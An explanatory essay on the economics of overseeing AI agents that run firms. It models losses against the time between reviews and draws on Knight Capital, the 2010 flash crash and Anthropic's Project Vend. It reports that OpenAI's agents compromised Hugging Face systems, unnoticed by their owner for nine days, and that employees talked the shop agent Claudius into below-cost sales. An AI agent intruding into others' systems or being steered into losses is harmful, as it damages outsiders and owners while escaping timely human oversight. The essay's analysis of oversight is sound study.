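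Suppose a firm has 100 units of capital, and a fault in its AI manager costs it 2 units an hour. The firm fails after 50 hours. If the fault starts just after a weekly review, the firm fails almost five days before the owner next looks at the accounts. If she reviews them every 24 hours, she loses at most 48 units, as long as she can stop the fault at once. More generally, the most she can lose from one fault is

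L = min[K, r(T + d)],

where K is the firm's capital, r the loss per hour, T the time between reviews and d the time she needs to stop the fault once she has seen it. The table assumes that d is zero.

| Time between reviews | Largest loss at 2 units an hour | Largest loss at 20 units an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 100 | 100 |
| One day | 48 | 100 |
| Two hours | 4 | 40 |
| Ten minutes | 0.3 | 3.3 |

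An agent that works ten times as fast may also lose money ten times as fast, in which case the firm lasts only five hours. Daily reviews then give little protection, because if the fault starts at a random time of day, there is a 79 per cent chance that the firm fails before the next review.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 its software took 45 minutes to build up positions that cost the firm more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed the events in its case against Knight, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

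Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once a customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code that reused the switch that had turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing the new code, and nobody checked the work.

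When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' orders. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

Knight had a chance to prevent this in the 89 minutes before the market opened, almost twice as long as the 45 minutes of trading that followed. Between 8:01 and the opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

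Senior staff noticed a problem when the market opened, because a huge position was building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not show limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well. In the formula, T was short and most of the damage came from d.

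The router had no aims of its own to pursue against its owner's wishes, so any agency problem lay with Knight's managers, who had spent too little on checks. In October 2011, a trading desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data in live trading. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

Competition may even have added to the risk. The new code let Knight's customers take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme that was approved on 3 July and started on 1 August. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012), a quarterly report to investors, warned that the programme could take business from Knight. The firm therefore had a commercial reason to be ready on the first day, though the SEC does not say that Knight hurried.

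### What the threat of closure did to Knight

At the end of June, Knight had $365 million in cash and $1.5 billion in equity (assets minus debts). The loss was larger than its cash but less than a third of its equity. Even so, Knight was close to collapse because it depended on funding that it had to renew daily, and its customers and trading partners were losing confidence in it, as Knight Capital Group (2012) explained in a notice about its rescue.

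The rescue came on 6 August, five days after the error. Investors paid $400 million for preferred shares that they could convert into about 73 per cent of the company, which would leave existing shareholders with the rest. Stock exchange rules would normally have required a shareholder vote, but a committee of Knight's board decided that waiting for one would endanger the firm, so the deal went ahead without it.

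They also paid heavily for the rescue. The investors got their shares for about $1.50 each, while Knight's equity at the end of June came to about $15 a share. If we measure by equity and ignore tax, the old shareholders' stake fell from $1.5 billion to about $390 million. The trading error accounts for $460 million of that fall and the terms of the rescue for about $650 million. (The stock market may have valued the shares below $15, in which case the rescue cost them less.)

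Knight's managers did better at first. The chief executive, Tom Joyce, said that the new investors supported him and his team, according to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (2012). Two large brokerages soon resumed sending Knight their orders. Knight Capital Group (2012) listed another electronic trading firm, GETCO, among the investors, and the two companies combined in July 2013. The SEC (2013) announced in October 2013 that Knight had agreed to settle with it for $12 million, less than 3 per cent of what the error had cost.

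So customers and lenders did discipline Knight within days, which is very fast compared with most bankruptcies but was still much too slow to save the owners' money. Fear of this outcome might have led Knight's managers to install better checks beforehand, but it was not enough.

### Harm that spreads before any firm fails

Knight's error also moved prices for other traders, some of whom lost money while others gained. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10 per cent while Knight was doing more than half the trading.

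In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, outsiders suffered more and no firm had to fail first. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the findings by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. At 2:32 p.m., a group of mutual funds started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The funds used a program that kept its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the same seller had earlier needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts when it also used manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

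The program used trading volume to gauge how easily the market could absorb its sales. But high-speed trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Volume rose while real buyers disappeared, so the program sold faster.

The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. Then the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

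The trouble had already spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had sensibly programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, to protect their own capital. When many paused at once, some sellers could find no genuine buyers. A few shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels, but someone who had sold at half the 2:40 price got nothing back.

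The Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points, and CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) put the temporary fall in market value at $1 trillion. Most of that value returned the same day, so the figure greatly overstates the lasting damage. But the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) notes that some investors sold at a loss on the way down. We also can't blame everything on one trading program. Investors were already nervous about European debt, and Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit.

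Rivals reacted within seconds that afternoon and made the fall worse. The exchange stopped it by pausing trading. Regulators then tested a rule that halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Such a pause gives people more time to notice a fault and protects people with no connection to the firm at fault.

### Nine days in July 2026

The owner of an AI agent may be among the last to learn what it has done. OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI determined on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the next day.

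OpenAI therefore made the connection nine days after the attack began and four days after the victim made it public. Until then, customers and investors would not have known which company was responsible, so competition could not have disciplined that company for the harm.

### Shops run by AI agents

AI agents running shops have lost money more slowly. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom, run by a version of Claude named Claudius. The shop lost money over time, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

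Claudius's instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It sold at a loss anyway. The warning was clearly not enough to make Claudius run the shop carefully, but we can't tell whether it made any difference without a similar shop whose agent had no such warning.

Anthropic bore these losses as the owner, while employees got cheap tungsten, so part of the loss was a transfer from one to the other. The same happened on a larger scale when users persuaded agents running vending machines in offices and newsrooms to give stock away. The losses came to more than $1,000, according to the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents. Customers usually discipline a firm by leaving when it serves them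 badly. These customers noticed the fault before the owner corrected it, but they had reason to stay because they gained from it.

Anthropic concluded from the first shop that it "would not hire Claudius", but thought most of the failures had clear remedies. It later gave the shop better models, better tools and more bureaucracy, and The Decoder reports that the shop then made a profit. The agent could still make legal mistakes and fall for customers' tricks.

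The owner made all of these corrections, and none of the accounts mentions a rival shop. Anthropic could wait because the sums were tiny and the losses built up slowly. Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco and café in Stockholm presumably have competitors nearby, so they would be better places to learn whether rivals make an AI shopkeeper more careful.

### Managers who think faster than their owners

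Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy whose workers are "ems", computer copies of particular human brains. An em thinks faster if someone pays for more hardware. Hanson expects the cost to rise roughly in proportion to speed, and typical ems to run about a thousand times as fast as people.

He also expects managers to run faster than the workers they manage. A manager who thinks four times as fast as her staff has 32 hours of thinking time in their eight-hour day, so she can check much more of their work. In an AI-run organisation, the owner is a person and thinks more slowly than the agents she oversees. An agent that ran a thousand times as fast as she does would get 42 days of thinking time in an hour, and 19 years between weekly reviews.

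The owner could appoint a fast AI overseer to check the manager. This would shorten the time between reviews, but she would have to trust the overseer, and she could check its work no faster than she could check the manager's.

In Hanson's account, speed also divides cultures. Ems that run at very different speeds can't easily talk to each other, so they mostly mix with others of about their own speed. A fast group's habits can change a great deal in what a slower group experiences as a few days. An owner might approve of how her AI agents work together at one review and find them working together quite differently at the next.

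Ems would have human memories and live continuous lives, which makes them a poor guide to some AI agents. An agent that starts each task with no memory of the last one can't build up 19 years of habits in a week, however fast it runs. Agents that keep shared records or leave one another messages are more like the ems Hanson describes, but their owners can reset those records, while an ordinary firm can't erase what its staff remember.

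Rivals are also a less useful yardstick when firms change at different speeds. Suppose an AI manager changes one paint factory's working methods every hour, while a human manager changes a rival factory's methods once a year. The first factory's monthly profit would reflect the average of about 700 methods, while the rival's would reflect only one. Comparing the two profits might help the first factory's owner decide whether to keep her manager, but it would not show her which methods had lost money.

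### When speed helps the owner

Owners can often notice and replace a bad AI manager faster than a bad human one. Suppose a human manager wastes $2,000 a day, and the owner takes 30 days to notice and another 90 to replace him. She loses $240,000. If an AI manager wastes $20,000 a day, but she notices after one day and installs another model an hour later, she loses about $21,000.

Replacing a manager quickly helps the owner only if she has something better to install. Knight's engineers replaced code within minutes, but they replaced the good version with the bad one. The owner must also be able to undo what the manager did, unless there is little to undo, because removing a faulty program does not cancel the trades it has already made.

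Frequent reviews cost money as well. If each review costs c and faults start at random at a rate of f an hour, then reviews every T hours cost on average

c/T + frT/2

an hour, as long as the owner catches faults before the firm fails. The first term is the price of the reviews. The second is the loss from faults, which on average run for half the time between reviews. The total is lowest when T = √(2c/fr).

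Suppose the firm that loses 2 units an hour during a fault has one fault every 1,000 hours and pays 0.6 units for each review. The table compares it with a firm that does ten times as much work an hour, has faults ten times as often, and loses money ten times as fast during each one.

| Firm | Best time between reviews | Cost per hour | Cost per unit of work (original firm = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
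| Original speed | 24 hours | 0.05 | 1 |
| Ten times as fast, same cost per review | 2.4 hours | 0.49 | 1 |
| Ten times as fast, reviews a tenth as expensive | 46 minutes | 0.15 | 0.32 |

In the second row, the owner loses ten times as much per hour but gets ten times as much work done, so her loss per unit of work is the same. If software also makes reviews cheaper, the faster firm wastes less of her money than the slow one.

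These results assume that the owner can review the firm as often as the formula recommends. Ten reviews a day may be too many if a person has to read the agent's decisions each time. Reviewing that often may also be useless if the figures she needs arrive more slowly. For instance, she may have to leave a new paint outdoors for a winter to find out whether it peels.

### When bankruptcy is too small a penalty

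An owner decides how often to review the firm based on her own losses. Suppose the fault in the original firm also does 10 units of harm an hour to people outside it. If nobody stops it, outsiders lose 500 units before the firm fails, which is five times the firm's capital. With daily reviews, they lose up to 240. If the owner also had to pay for this harm, she would review the firm every 10 hours instead of every 24.

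A law that made firms pay for such harm would help only partly, because shareholders have limited liability. They can lose what they have invested in a firm but don't have to pay its remaining debts. This makes people willing to invest in firms they can't watch closely, but it also means that no fine or lawsuit can cost them more than the firm is worth.

Suppose an AI manager finds a way of working that adds $1 million a year to the profits of a firm worth $20 million. The method also has a 1 per cent chance each year of doing $500 million of damage to others, and the firm is legally liable for all of it. The damage averages $5 million a year, so the method does far more harm than good. But the shareholders can lose only their $20 million, which averages $200,000 a year, so they gain $800,000 a year from the method. A manager that does exactly what they want will use it, and there is no agency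 cost.

Competition can weaken this restraint further. If new rivals cut the firm's value from $20 million to $5 million, the shareholders' expected loss falls from $200,000 a year to $50,000. Competition is also unlikely to force such firms out of the market before a disaster. About 90 per cent of the firms that use the method will go ten years without one, and in that time they earn $10 million more than careful rivals, some of which may have to close.

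Compulsory insurance against the full damage would change the owners' choice, because a fair premium would be $5 million a year and they would earn only an extra $1 million. But the insurer would have to know roughly how likely the disaster was, and with a new kind of AI manager it might have no past accidents to judge by. A regulator could instead require the firm to hold more capital, which would give its owners more to lose. To cover the whole $500 million, they would have to put up 25 times what the firm is worth.
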